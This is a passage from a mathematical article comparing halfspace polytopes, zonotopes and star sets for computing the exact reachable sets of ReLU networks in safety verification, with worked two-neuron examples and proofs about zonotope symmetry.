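# Star sets, halfspace polytopes and zonotopes for computing the reachable sets of ReLU networks

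## Reachable sets of ReLU networks and three ways to store them

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing it through a chain of layers. In a ReLU network each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), to every coordinate separately, so that positive values go through unchanged and negative values become zero. Each coordinate of a layer belongs to one neuron. If h₀ is the input, layer i computes

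zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then hᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ).

In many networks the last layer leaves out the ReLU and returns zᵢ itself.

Someone using a ReLU network in an aircraft may need a guarantee that it never gives certain outputs. Testing cannot provide this guarantee because a region of input space contains infinitely many points, and even well-trained networks can react unexpectedly to slight changes of input, as Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) point out in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*. Reachability analysis passes the whole region through the layers and examines the resulting set of outputs, called the reachable set. For a ReLU network, this set consists of flat-sided pieces. Halfspace polytopes, zonotopes and star sets are three ways to store these pieces, and they differ considerably in which steps of the computation they make easy.

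### The safety question

If the whole network computes the function F and I is the set of inputs of interest, the reachable set is F(I) = {F(x) : x in I}. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) state the verification problem using linear inequalities for both the inputs, I = {x : Ax ≤ b}, and the forbidden outputs, U = {y : A′y ≤ b′}. The network is safe on I exactly when F(I) and U share no points. If they do, some input in I produces a forbidden output, and a good tool returns that input as a counterexample.

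In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues instead start from a set S of permitted outputs and ask whether F(I) meets the complement of S. The difference is small, because an output is outside S if it breaks any of the inequalities that define S. The complement is therefore a union of halfspaces (a halfspace is everything on one side of a hyperplane), which can be checked one at a time.

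ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a recurring benchmark in this literature. According to Bak and colleagues, the system originally looked up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, which its designers compressed into 45 networks totalling 3 megabytes. Two of the system's inputs take only discrete values, and these select the network. Each network has 5 inputs for the state of the aircraft, 5 outputs that determine the advisory, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50. The compression is inexact, so the networks may not behave as the table did. Ten properties, all linear inequalities, define the required behaviour. Property 3 requires a turn command when two aircraft approach head-on. Property 1 requires the first output to stay at or below 1500 over a stated set of inputs, so its unsafe set is a single halfspace. The networks are tiny by current standards, but researchers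 still compare tools on them, for example in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026).

A small ReLU network is not necessarily easy to verify. The problem is NP-complete (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a proof), so no method runs in polynomial time on every instance unless P equals NP.

### Pushing a set through the network

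Tran and colleagues proposed an exact algorithm, which Bak and colleagues later sped up. It applies the network's layers in order to a set of points instead of a single point, starting with the input set I at the first layer.

1. Apply the layer's affine map to the set.
2. Take the next neuron and find the smallest and largest value of its coordinate over the set.
3. If the smallest value is at least zero, leave the set alone. If the largest value is at most zero, replace the coordinate by zero throughout.
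4. If the range runs from negative to positive, the neuron is unstable. Split the set into the part where the coordinate is at least zero and the part where it is at most zero. Keep the nonnegative part as it is, set the coordinate to zero in the other, and carry both on separately.
5. After the layer's last neuron, move to the next layer. After the last layer, check whether the set meets U.

The two parts of a split share the boundary where the coordinate equals zero. This overlap doesn't affect the result, because both rules leave those points unchanged.

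Tran and colleagues illustrate how a ReLU splits a set by applying it to the first coordinate of the square [-1, 1]². The right half of the square is unchanged, and the left half collapses onto the vertical segment from (0, -1) to (0, 1). That segment is an edge of the right half, so the union is a rectangle. The union is usually less simple. Applying the same ReLU to the segment from (-1, 2) to (1, 0) leaves the part from (0, 1) to (1, 0) unchanged but moves the rest onto the vertical axis, between (0, 2) and (0, 1). The result is a bent line, which is not convex because a convex set contains the segment between any two of its points. One neuron can therefore turn a convex set into a non-convex one, which a format limited to convex sets cannot store as a single set.

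The reachable set of a ReLU network is a union of convex pieces. If we fix whether each neuron is on or off, each ReLU becomes either the identity or zero, the network reduces to a single affine map, and the inputs that produce this pattern form a polyhedron, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) explains. Affine maps send polyhedra to polyhedra, so each on/off pattern contributes at most one convex piece. A network with N neurons has 2^N patterns.

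This bound holds for any representation. Replacing polytopes with star sets changes the computation needed for each piece but not the number of pieces.

For an ACAS Xu network the bound is 2^300, or roughly 10^90, and computing the reachable set would be infeasible if the real number were close to that. Tran and colleagues and Bak and colleagues both observe that it is usually far smaller. One reason is that many neurons keep the same sign over the whole set and never cause a split. Another is that the neurons' signs are not independent. The 50 neurons of the first ACAS Xu layer correspond to 50 hyperplanes in a five-dimensional input space, which divide it into at most 2,369,936 regions, compared with about 10^15 conceivable sign patterns.

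Even the actual number can be too large. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes exact computation with star sets as often infeasible for very large networks. The usual alternative is to compute an enclosure, a set that contains the true reachable set and possibly other points. If the enclosure does not intersect U, the network is safe, but an intersection is inconclusive because it may contain only those extra points.

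### What a representation has to provide

Bak and colleagues' pseudocode works with any set representation that provides six functions: converting the input set, applying an affine map, finding the sign of a coordinate, cutting with a halfspace, setting a coordinate to zero, and testing for intersection with U.

Apart from the initial conversion, these operations reduce to four: affine maps, halfspace cuts, range queries and emptiness checks. Setting coordinate j to zero is an affine map, since it multiplies by the identity matrix with its j-th diagonal entry replaced by zero. Finding the sign of a coordinate is a range query, which computes the smallest and largest values the coordinate takes over the set. To test whether the set intersects U, one can cut it with each of U's halfspaces and check whether the result is empty.

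Exact propagation needs a family of sets that is closed under affine maps and cuts, meaning that applying either operation to a set in the family always produces another set in the family. If a result falls outside the family, the program has to store an enclosure of it or switch to another format.

The list does not include the Minkowski sum of two sets, which consists of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Reachability analysis of linear control systems relies heavily on this operation. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) recommends zonotopes for such systems largely because linear maps and Minkowski sums of zonotopes take little computation. Exact propagation through a ReLU network needs halfspace cuts at every unstable neuron but no Minkowski sums, so a set representation that works well for linear control systems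 is not necessarily a good choice for ReLU networks.

### The four definitions

A halfspace polytope is a list of linear inequalities:

{x : Ax ≤ b}.

Each row of A, with its entry of b, describes one halfspace, and the set is the intersection of these halfspaces. The format covers both bounded and unbounded sets, but Althoff and colleagues reserve the word "polytope" for bounded sets and use "polyhedron" for the general case.

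A bounded polytope also has a vertex representation, the list of its corner points v₁, …, v_r. The set is then every weighted average of the corners:

{λ₁v₁ + … + λ_r v_r : every λ_k ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_r = 1}.

One can always convert a bounded halfspace polytope to its vertex representation and back, but the two representations can differ greatly in size. For example, a cube in n dimensions has 2n inequalities and 2^n vertices. Vertices matter here mainly because applying a general affine map to a halfspace polytope tends to require converting it to vertices and back, which is slow.

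A zonotope is an affine image of a box:

{c + Gα : every coefficient α_j lies in [-1, 1]}.

Here c is the centre and the columns of G are the generators. The set consists of all points reachable from c by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by at most its length. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) describe a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional hypercube under the projection G.

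A star set replaces the box by an arbitrary halfspace polytope:

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

The columns of V are again generators, though papers on star sets usually call them basis vectors. The constraints Cα ≤ d are the predicate, which restricts only the coefficients α. The centre and the generators map those coefficients to points in the space of the current layer.

Halfspace and vertex descriptions are standard convex geometry, which Xiang and colleagues applied to ReLU networks. Zonotopes were adopted from control theory, where Girard (2005) used them in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, and *AI2* by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied them to neural networks. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) devised star sets in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* to verify linear systems from a few simulations, and Tran and colleagues later applied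 them to neural networks. All three are available in NNV, a verification tool that *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys.

Duggirala and Viswanathan's original definition of a star set allowed any predicate, so a star set could be a disc or even a non-convex shape, but it allowed at most as many basis vectors as the space has dimensions. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, restricted the predicate to linear constraints and dropped the limit on basis vectors. Work on ReLU networks uses this linear version, which is the one defined above. The difference matters when reading comparisons. Althoff and colleagues class star sets as non-convex and list no closed formula for intersecting them, which is correct for arbitrary predicates. If the predicate is linear, however, there is a simple formula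 for intersecting a star set with a halfspace.

### Which sets each family can express

Every halfspace polytope and every zonotope is a star set. The polytope {x : Ax ≤ b} is the star set with c = 0, V = I (the identity matrix), C = A and d = b, so x = α and the predicate is the original list of inequalities. A zonotope with p generators is the star set with the same c and with V = G. Its predicate describes the box by the inequalities α_j ≤ 1 and -α_j ≤ 1 for each j, so it has 2p rows.

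The converse holds for halfspace polytopes. An affine image of a polyhedron is again a polyhedron, so for every star set with a linear predicate there is some list of inequalities Ax ≤ b that describes the same points. The two families contain exactly the same sets, the convex polyhedra. Star sets express nothing new, then, and any advantage they have must come from the cost of working with them. (Finding that A and b for a given star set can be laborious.)

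Zonotopes are a much smaller family. Flipping the sign of every coefficient turns the point c + Gα into c - Gα, its mirror image through the centre, and the flipped coefficients still lie in the box. Every zonotope is therefore symmetric about its centre, so a triangle cannot be a zonotope. In the plane, every centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope, but in three or more dimensions central symmetry is not enough. A regular octahedron is centrally symmetric, but its faces are triangles, and every face of a zonotope must itself be a zonotope.

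Zonotopes are also always bounded, because their coefficients are. Any set described by a finite list of vertices is bounded too. Halfspace polytopes and star sets can be unbounded, as with the set described by the single inequality x₁ ≥ 0. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, found that exact analysis with star sets works on unbounded inputs with the same steps as on bounded ones. Their enclosure method needed new rules, because it relies on finite lower and upper bounds for each unstable neuron.

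### A two-neuron example

A single layer with two inputs is enough to show what each operation does. Let the inputs range over the square [-1, 1]², and let the first layer have the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, -1]] and zero bias. The first neuron then receives y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the second receives y₂ = x₁ - x₂. Before the layer acts, the input square looks like this in the four formats:

| Format | Stored data for the square [-1, 1]² |
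|---|---|
| Halfspace polytope | x₁ ≤ 1, -x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, -x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Vertex representation | (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1), (-1, -1) |
| Zonotope | centre (0, 0); generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Star set | centre (0, 0); basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1); predicate α₁ ≤ 1, -α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ 1, -α₂ ≤ 1 |

The affine map sends the square to the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, whose corners are (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). Both coordinates range from -2 to 2 over the diamond, so both neurons are unstable.

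## Affine maps of polytopes, zonotopes and star sets

Exact propagation applies an affine map x → Wx + b to every piece of the set at the start of every layer, and another each time it sets a coordinate to zero. A representation for which affine maps are slow to compute therefore performs poorly on networks with many layers, as Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*.

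For any W and b, an affine map takes polytopes to polytopes, zonotopes to zonotopes and star sets to star sets. The formats differ in how much computation it takes to find the new set's representation from the old one's. Zonotopes, star sets and vertex lists need only a matrix multiplication. For halfspace polytopes, the computation depends on W and ranges from a simple substitution to an exponential number of steps.

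### Zonotopes, star sets and vertex lists

Let W have m rows and n columns, and take a star set with p basis vectors. Inserting a point of the set into the map gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The right-hand side is again a centre plus a combination of basis vectors, with the same coefficients α. So the new star set has centre Wc + b, basis matrix WV and the same predicate Cα ≤ d. The same holds for a zonotope, with G in place of V and the box unchanged. In the running example, the centre stays at (0, 0), the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1) and (1, -1), and the coefficients still range over [-1, 1], which gives the diamond.

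This calculation doesn't require an inverse of W, and it works for any constraints on α. It therefore also applies to the hexatopes and octatopes of Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, which are affine images of sets whose constraints involve at most two coefficients each, and so lie between zonotopes and star sets. The formula also applies to other architectures. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) propagates star sets exactly through each linear graph convolution, and only its treatment of the ReLU introduces an error.

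The affine map takes mn(p + 1) multiplications, mn for the centre and mn for each of the p generators. The number of constraints in the predicate doesn't affect this count. Althoff and colleagues give the order of growth as mn², which agrees with the count for a set with n generators. Bak and colleagues note that five generators are enough for the input set of an ACAS Xu network, and exact propagation with star sets never adds any. A map between two layers of 50 neurons then takes 50 × 50 × 6 = 15,000 multiplications, six times as many as for a single point.

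Because α never changes, a star set also records which input each of its points came from. If the input set has c = 0 and V = I, then α is the network's input, and the point with coefficients α in any later piece is the value the network computes from that input. Tran and colleagues use this to recover the complete set of inputs that lead to a forbidden output.

A vertex list is mapped corner by corner, from v_k to Wv_k + b. Since the weights λ_k of a weighted average add up to 1, the average of the new corners is the image of the average of the old ones:

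Σ λ_k(Wv_k + b) = W(Σ λ_k v_k) + b.

Mapping the corners also works for every W. Some of the mapped points may no longer be corners, but keeping them doesn't change the polytope, and one linear program (LP) per point is enough to find them. With r corners the map takes rmn multiplications, which is impractical when r is very large. A box with five inputs has only 32 corners, but one with 100 inputs has about 10^30.

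### Halfspace polytopes: three kinds of matrix

Papers on star sets often say they abandon halfspace polytopes because affine maps of them are slow to compute. Bak and colleagues write in one place that affine maps of polytopes require a conversion between halfspaces and vertices, but elsewhere in the same paper they say only that there is no known efficient way to compute *general* affine maps in high dimensions. The second statement is the accurate one, since many affine maps of halfspace polytopes can be computed efficiently.

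Write the polytope as {x : Ax ≤ g}, to keep its right-hand side apart from the bias b. If W is square and invertible, every image point y comes from exactly one x, namely x = W⁻¹(y - b). Substituting this into the inequalities gives

AW⁻¹y ≤ g + AW⁻¹b.

The new list is as long as the old one. Computing the inverse takes on the order of n³ operations, but a program needs to do this only once per layer, because all pieces of the set go through the same W. In the example, x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and x₂ = (y₁ - y₂)/2. The inequalities -1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 become

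-2 ≤ y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and -2 ≤ y₁ - y₂ ≤ 2,

which is the diamond in halfspace form.

*Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) describes linear maps of halfspace polytopes as simple if the matrix is invertible and exponential in the dimension otherwise. However, linear algebra alone is also enough when the matrix has more rows than columns and its columns are linearly independent (full column rank). Such a matrix has no inverse, but it maps distinct points to distinct points. One can pick n linearly independent rows of W, solve those n equations for x, and substitute the result into Ax ≤ g as before. The other m - n rows become equalities that give the remaining coordinates of y in terms of the chosen ones. For instance, the map x → (x, 2x) sends the interval -1 ≤ x ≤ 1 to the set given by -1 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ = 2y₁. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network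 takes 5 inputs to 50 neurons, so if its weight matrix has rank 5, the ten inequalities of an input box become ten inequalities and 45 equalities.

The hard case is a W that is many-to-one, which means that its rank is smaller than n. The image is then

{y : some x satisfies both Ax ≤ g and Wx + b = y},

and a list of inequalities in y alone requires getting rid of x. If W has rank r, the equations determine r of the x-variables. The other n - r have to be eliminated from the inequalities. An image classifier with 784 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer would need at least 684 eliminations before it reached its first ReLU.

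### Setting a coordinate to zero

Choosing networks whose weight matrices are all invertible or have full column rank is not enough to stay with halfspace polytopes, because the ReLU can apply a matrix with neither property. Setting coordinate j to zero after a split multiplies by M, the identity matrix with its j-th diagonal entry replaced by zero. M has rank n - 1 and no inverse, since it maps every line parallel to the j-th axis to a point. The same happens without a split when a neuron's input is nonpositive over the whole set.

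Xiang and colleagues correctly write the ReLU for a fixed on/off pattern as y = Px, where P is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. But in the 2017 version, their final formula for the image of a polytope only combines the old inequalities with the sign conditions and never applies P. For the part of the diamond with y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, the formula gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (-2, 0) and (0, 2), but the true image is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).

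Strictly, the difficulty depends on whether M merges points *of the set*. The image of a five-dimensional input box in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network satisfies 45 equalities. If a coordinate appears in one of them, a program can solve that equality for the coordinate and substitute the result into the other constraints, which adds no inequalities. Zeroing a coordinate therefore takes little computation as long as the neurons that are still on determine the input, which requires at least five of them. If too few are still on, or if the set fills its space from the start, as the diamond does, the program must eliminate the coordinate from the inequalities.

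### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Joseph Fourier found the standard method for this in the 1820s, and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. It removes one variable at a time. Khanna (2026) sets out the procedure in *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination*. To eliminate yⱼ from a system of m inequalities:

1. Sort the inequalities by the sign of yⱼ's coefficient. After division by the size of the coefficient, a positive sign gives an upper bound yⱼ ≤ U and a negative sign gives a lower bound L ≤ yⱼ. Here U and L are expressions in the other variables.
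2. Copy the inequalities that do not contain yⱼ.
3. For every pair of a lower bound L and an upper bound U, write down L ≤ U.

The new system no longer contains yⱼ. A point satisfies it exactly when some value of yⱼ extends that point to a solution of the old system. Such a value exists if and only if the largest lower bound on yⱼ is at most the smallest upper bound, that is, if every lower bound is at most every upper bound.

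For the half of the diamond with y₁ ≤ 0, the system has five inequalities: the four of the diamond and the cut itself. Three are upper bounds on y₁, namely 2 - y₂, 2 + y₂ and 0. Two are lower bounds, -2 - y₂ and y₂ - 2. They form six pairs:

| Lower bound on y₁ | with y₁ ≤ 2 - y₂ | with y₁ ≤ 2 + y₂ | with y₁ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 - y₂ | -2 ≤ 2 | y₂ ≥ -2 | y₂ ≥ -2 |
| y₂ - 2 | y₂ ≤ 2 | -2 ≤ 2 | y₂ ≤ 2 |

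Two of the six inequalities are trivial and two are duplicates, which leaves -2 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2. Adding the constraint y₁ = 0 gives the segment from (0, -2) to (0, 2).

Six is also the most inequalities that one elimination can produce from five. If m₊ inequalities bound the eliminated variable from above, m₋ bound it from below and m₀ don't involve it, the new system has m₊m₋ + m₀ inequalities. The product is largest when the upper and lower bounds are evenly divided, so one step can produce up to m²/4 inequalities (rounded down) from m ≥ 4. This quadratic growth can repeat at each step, and Khanna's bound after d eliminations is 4(m/4)^(2^d). For eight inequalities, the bound is 16, 64, 1,024 and 262,144 after one, two, three and four steps.

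Nearly all of these inequalities are redundant. Every inequality that the final projection needs is a combination of at most d + 1 of the original ones. For eight inequalities and four eliminations, that means at most 218 inequalities, provided that the projection has full dimension. A program therefore has to prune as it goes. To test an inequality exactly, it solves one LP that maximises the left-hand side subject to all the other inequalities, and it deletes the inequality if the maximum does not exceed the right-hand side. According to *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018), pruning of this kind reduces the running time from doubly exponential to singly exponential.

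Jean-Louis Imbert devised a faster test, which only counts how many original inequalities went into each new one. It misses some redundant inequalities, which is a reason to run the LPs after it. However, Khanna found that alternating the two tests can delete too much, and gives a system of four inequalities for which the combination deletes everything. This happens because Imbert's test may discard an inequality that is implied by another one after the LP test has already deleted that other one. A verifier with this bug would treat an enclosure as the exact set and could report a safe network as unsafe. Restarting Imbert's records after every round of LPs fixes the bug. On random polytopes, Khanna's rule for choosing the next variable to eliminate cut the running time by factors of 6 to 25 compared with a fixed order.

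### The detour through vertices

Instead of using elimination, one can compute the corners of the polytope, map each one, and then find the inequalities of the convex hull of the mapped corners. Some early verifiers worked this way. For the half-diamond, the corners are (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). Zeroing the first coordinate moves (-2, 0) to (0, 0), which lies between the other two corners, so the hull is the same segment as before, from (0, -2) to (0, 2).

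The mapping is trivial, and the difficulty is in the two conversions. The polytope may have exponentially many corners even if its image has few. It is also unclear whether the conversions are efficient relative to the size of their output. In *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*, Tiwary (2008) describes the complexity of listing a bounded polytope's corners as unknown, and *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) still reports no algorithm that is polynomial in the dimension and in the sizes of input and output.

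Tiwary also proved that computing the inequalities of a projection from those of the original polytope is NP-hard, even if the running time is allowed to grow with the length of the output. So unless P equals NP, no method can avoid the large intermediate systems for every polytope. The result concerns arbitrary polytopes and projections, so the ones that arise in a particular network are not necessarily hard.

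### The same step on a star set

For a star set, zeroing coordinate j means overwriting one entry of the centre and one row of V with zeros. In the half-diamond, the cut y₁ ≤ 0 has added the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 to the predicate. The basis matrix changes from [[1, 1], [1, -1]] to [[0, 0], [1, -1]], and the set becomes

{(0, α₁ - α₂) : -1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, -1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0}.

This is again the segment from (0, -2) to (0, 2), since α₁ - α₂ reaches 2 at α = (1, -1) and -2 at α = (-1, 1).

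A star set is defined by the equations y = c + Vα and the inequalities Cα ≤ d, which contain the same information as the system that Fourier–Motzkin elimination starts from. Elimination is necessary for a halfspace polytope because its inequalities must be in y alone, but a star set can keep the variables α. As a result, the star set's data does not include the bounds -2 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2, which the halfspace list shows directly. To find them, a program has to maximise and minimise α₁ - α₂ over the predicate, which takes two LPs.

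## Halfspace cuts and why a zonotope cannot store a ReLU split

At an unstable neuron, exact propagation splits the current set into the part with yⱼ ≥ 0 and the part with yⱼ ≤ 0. Each part is the intersection of the set with a halfspace {x : Hx ≤ g}, where H is a row vector and g is a number. For yⱼ ≤ 0, H has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and g is 0. For yⱼ ≥ 0, the 1 becomes -1. Halfspace polytopes and star sets can store each part by adding one inequality, but a zonotope usually cannot store it.

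### Cutting polytopes, vertex lists and star sets

A program cuts a halfspace polytope {x : Ax ≤ b} with the halfspace Hx ≤ g by appending the row H to A and the number g to b, which takes no arithmetic. Cutting the diamond to its right half adds the row -y₁ ≤ 0. Two of the four original rows are then redundant, which does no harm.

Cutting a vertex list takes more work, because the cut keeps the corners on the permitted side and creates new ones where edges cross the hyperplane. A program that doesn't know the edges can take every pair of corners on opposite sides, compute where the segment between them crosses the hyperplane, and discard the crossings that are not corners. With r corners there are at most r²/4 such pairs, and a cut with one halfspace takes polynomial time in the length of the list. *Constrained zonotopes* (Scott, Raimondo and colleagues, 2016) describes intersection in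 vertex form as NP-hard, but this refers to intersecting two polytopes that are both given as vertex lists.

For a star set, insert a point c + Vα into the inequality Hx ≤ g:

H(c + Vα) ≤ g, which is the same as (HV)α ≤ g - Hc.

The right-hand side is a number, and HV is a row with one entry per basis vector, so the cut is a linear inequality on the coefficients. The program adds it to the predicate as one more row. The centre and the basis matrix don't change. If the basis vectors are linearly dependent, several coefficient vectors can describe the same point x. Whether they satisfy the inequality depends only on x, so either all of them do or none does. The new star set therefore contains exactly the points of the old one that lie in the halfspace.

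A ReLU split doesn't even require multiplying H by V, because HV is row j of V, with its signs flipped for yⱼ ≥ 0. The diamond is centred at the origin and the first row of its basis matrix is (1, 1), so the cut y₁ ≥ 0 becomes -α₁ - α₂ ≤ 0.

This translation of a constraint on the current layer into one on the coefficients is called a pull-back. Here α is the network's input, so the new row also describes the inputs that switch the first neuron on, those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Koller and colleagues pull back the forbidden outputs instead. Their output enclosure is a zonotope with the input's coefficients plus some extra ones for approximation errors. For each inequality of the forbidden set, they set the extra coefficients to the values that make it easiest to satisfy, so the resulting inequality involves only the input's coefficients. Every input that violates it is safe and can be dropped. In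 their example, the first output is 1 + β₁/2 - β₂/2 and values of at least 3/2 are forbidden. The pull-back is β₁ - β₂ ≥ 1, which only an eighth of the input square satisfies.

### Lost symmetry

Cutting the diamond at y₁ ≥ 0 leaves the triangle with corners (0, 2), (0, -2) and (2, 0). Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and in a polygon with this symmetry each side is parallel to the opposite one. No two sides of a triangle are parallel, so the triangle is not a zonotope, and zonotopes are not closed under halfspace cuts.

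Suppose the cut is proper, meaning that g lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of Hx over the zonotope. The cut then leaves a zonotope exactly when all the generators not parallel to the cutting hyperplane (those with Hgⱼ ≠ 0) are multiples of a single vector.

If the generators that are not parallel to the cutting hyperplane are all parallel to one another, they add up to a single segment. The cut shortens this segment and does not change the other generators, so the result is a zonotope.

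For the converse, suppose that the cut set is symmetric about some point. Reflection through that point exchanges the largest and smallest values of Hx, so it maps the new face, where Hx = g, onto the old face where Hx is smallest. The two faces must therefore have the same shape and size. On the old face, every non-parallel generator has its coefficient fixed at -1 or 1, so only the parallel generators can move the point. But g lies strictly between the original extremes of Hx, so on the new face the coefficients of two non-parallel generators with different directions can change together while keeping Hx = g. This moves the point in a way that is impossible on the old face. The new face is then larger than the old one, which contradicts the symmetry.

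At a ReLU split, the Hgⱼ are, up to sign, the entries of one row of G, so a program can check the condition directly from the generators. The condition is the same for both halves, so a split gives either two zonotopes or none (before the program sets a coordinate to zero in one of them). For a box of inputs, the generators after the first affine map are multiples of the columns of the weight matrix. If a neuron has two nonzero weights whose columns point in different directions, neither half is centrally symmetric after a split on that neuron. This is true of practically every unstable neuron in an ordinary dense layer.

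The square in the illustration by Tran and colleagues is an exception, because a zonotope could store every set in the picture. The square's generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cut x₁ ≥ 0 is parallel to two of its sides. Only one generator has a nonzero first entry, so the cut just narrows that generator's range, and the right half is a rectangle. The picture correctly illustrates star sets, but it doesn't show this limitation of zonotopes. The network's weights usually mix the coordinates before the first cut, and then the sides of the set no longer line up with the axes.

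A zonotope can represent the output set of a ReLU exactly and still lose the relation between input and output. For a single neuron with input α in [-1, 1], the output set is the interval [0, 1], which is a zonotope with centre 0.5 and generator 0.5. Because the output is not an affine function of α, this zonotope needs a fresh coefficient, and it no longer records which output belongs to which input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states that zonotopes cannot exactly represent a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, which is true of the input-output relation but not of the output set in this example.

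### Faces must be symmetric too

An octahedron, with its triangular faces, is symmetric but no zonotope, because every face of a zonotope must be a zonotope too. To see why, take the face on which some linear function v·x is largest. Over a zonotope,

v·(c + Gα) = v·c + Σ (v·gⱼ)αⱼ.

At the maximum, αⱼ must be 1 or -1 wherever v·gⱼ is nonzero, while the other coefficients can take any value in [-1, 1]. The face is therefore a zonotope, since it consists of a fixed point plus every combination of the remaining generators with coefficients in [-1, 1].

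Two halfspace cuts can turn a cube into an octahedron. Restricting the cube [-1, 1]³ to the points with -1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 removes two opposite corners, and the remaining six are the corners of a slightly squashed octahedron. The first cut breaks the cube's central symmetry and the second restores it, but the result is still not a zonotope.

A polytope is a zonotope if and only if all its two-dimensional faces are centrally symmetric, a theorem quoted in *Riesz bases of exponentials for convex polytopes with symmetric faces* (Debernardi and Lev, 2019). It follows that the whole polytope is centrally symmetric too. In the plane, the only two-dimensional face is the polygon itself, so every centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope.

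### A convex ReLU image that is still not a zonotope

The first neuron collapses the left half of the diamond onto the longest edge of the right half, so only the right half, a triangle, remains. The second neuron cuts this triangle at y₂ = 0. The upper part stays, and the lower part collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which is an edge of the upper part. The exact ReLU image of the whole diamond is therefore the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

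This image is convex, so one halfspace polytope or one star set can store it, but no zonotope can. Non-convexity is a separate problem. For example, a ReLU can bend a slanted segment into a shape that is not convex, even though both of its pieces are segments and therefore zonotopes.

Exact propagation already keeps a list of sets, which handles non-convexity. A list handles lost symmetry poorly, however. The triangle (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) is the union of three overlapping parallelograms, one at each corner, with sides half as long as the triangle's, so a list of zonotopes can store it exactly. But the list needs three entries where a star set needs one, and later cuts would break up the parallelograms in turn.

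### The tightest zonotope around a triangle

When no zonotope represents a set exactly, even the smallest zonotope containing it may fit loosely. For example, every zonotope that contains a triangle T has at least twice the area of T.

Let m be the centre of such a zonotope. By symmetry, the zonotope also contains T′, the reflection of T through m. If m lies outside T, some line separates m from T, so T and T′ do not overlap and the zonotope's area is at least twice that of T.

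Suppose m lies inside T. Call the corners of T A, B and C, and call their reflections A′, B′ and C′. The zonotope is convex, so it contains the six triangles mAC′, mC′B, mBA′, mA′C, mCB′ and mB′A, which fit around m without overlapping. The triangle mAC′ has the same area as mAC, since C and C′ are equally far from the line through m and A. The same argument applies to the other five, so the six areas add up to twice the combined area of mAB, mBC and mCA, which is twice the area of T.

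Reflecting T through the midpoint of one side attains the bound, because T and T′ then form a parallelogram. (For parallelograms the bound is a known lemma, which *Points in a triangle forcing small triangles* (2008) uses for a different purpose.)

The right half of the diamond and its reflection through the midpoint of its longest side together form the whole diamond. The half has area 4 and the diamond has area 8, so the diamond is already one of the smallest-area zonotopes containing the half. A program that cuts the diamond and then encloses the result in a zonotope of smallest area may therefore end up with the original diamond.

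The layer's final output is the triangle of area 2, and the smallest zonotopes that enclose it have area 4. The square [0, 2]² is the only one of these without negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. But the square contains the point (2, 2), while the two true outputs never sum to more than 2. If sums above 3 are forbidden, the layer is safe, but we cannot prove that with this enclosure. Practical zonotope methods enclose the ReLU without cutting first, and their enclosures also have an area of at least 4 on this example.

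### Constraining the coefficients

The symmetry of a zonotope comes from the symmetry of the box of coefficients, so one can get rid of it by constraining the coefficients. Scott and colleagues introduced the constrained zonotope, which adds linear equations to the box:

{c + Gξ : every ξⱼ lies in [-1, 1], and Aξ = b}.

Their first example has three generators in the plane, (1.5, 1), (-1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -1), and the single equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = -1. The points of the coefficient cube that satisfy the equation form a triangle, which the generators map to the triangle with corners (2.5, 1.5), (-3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -2.5).

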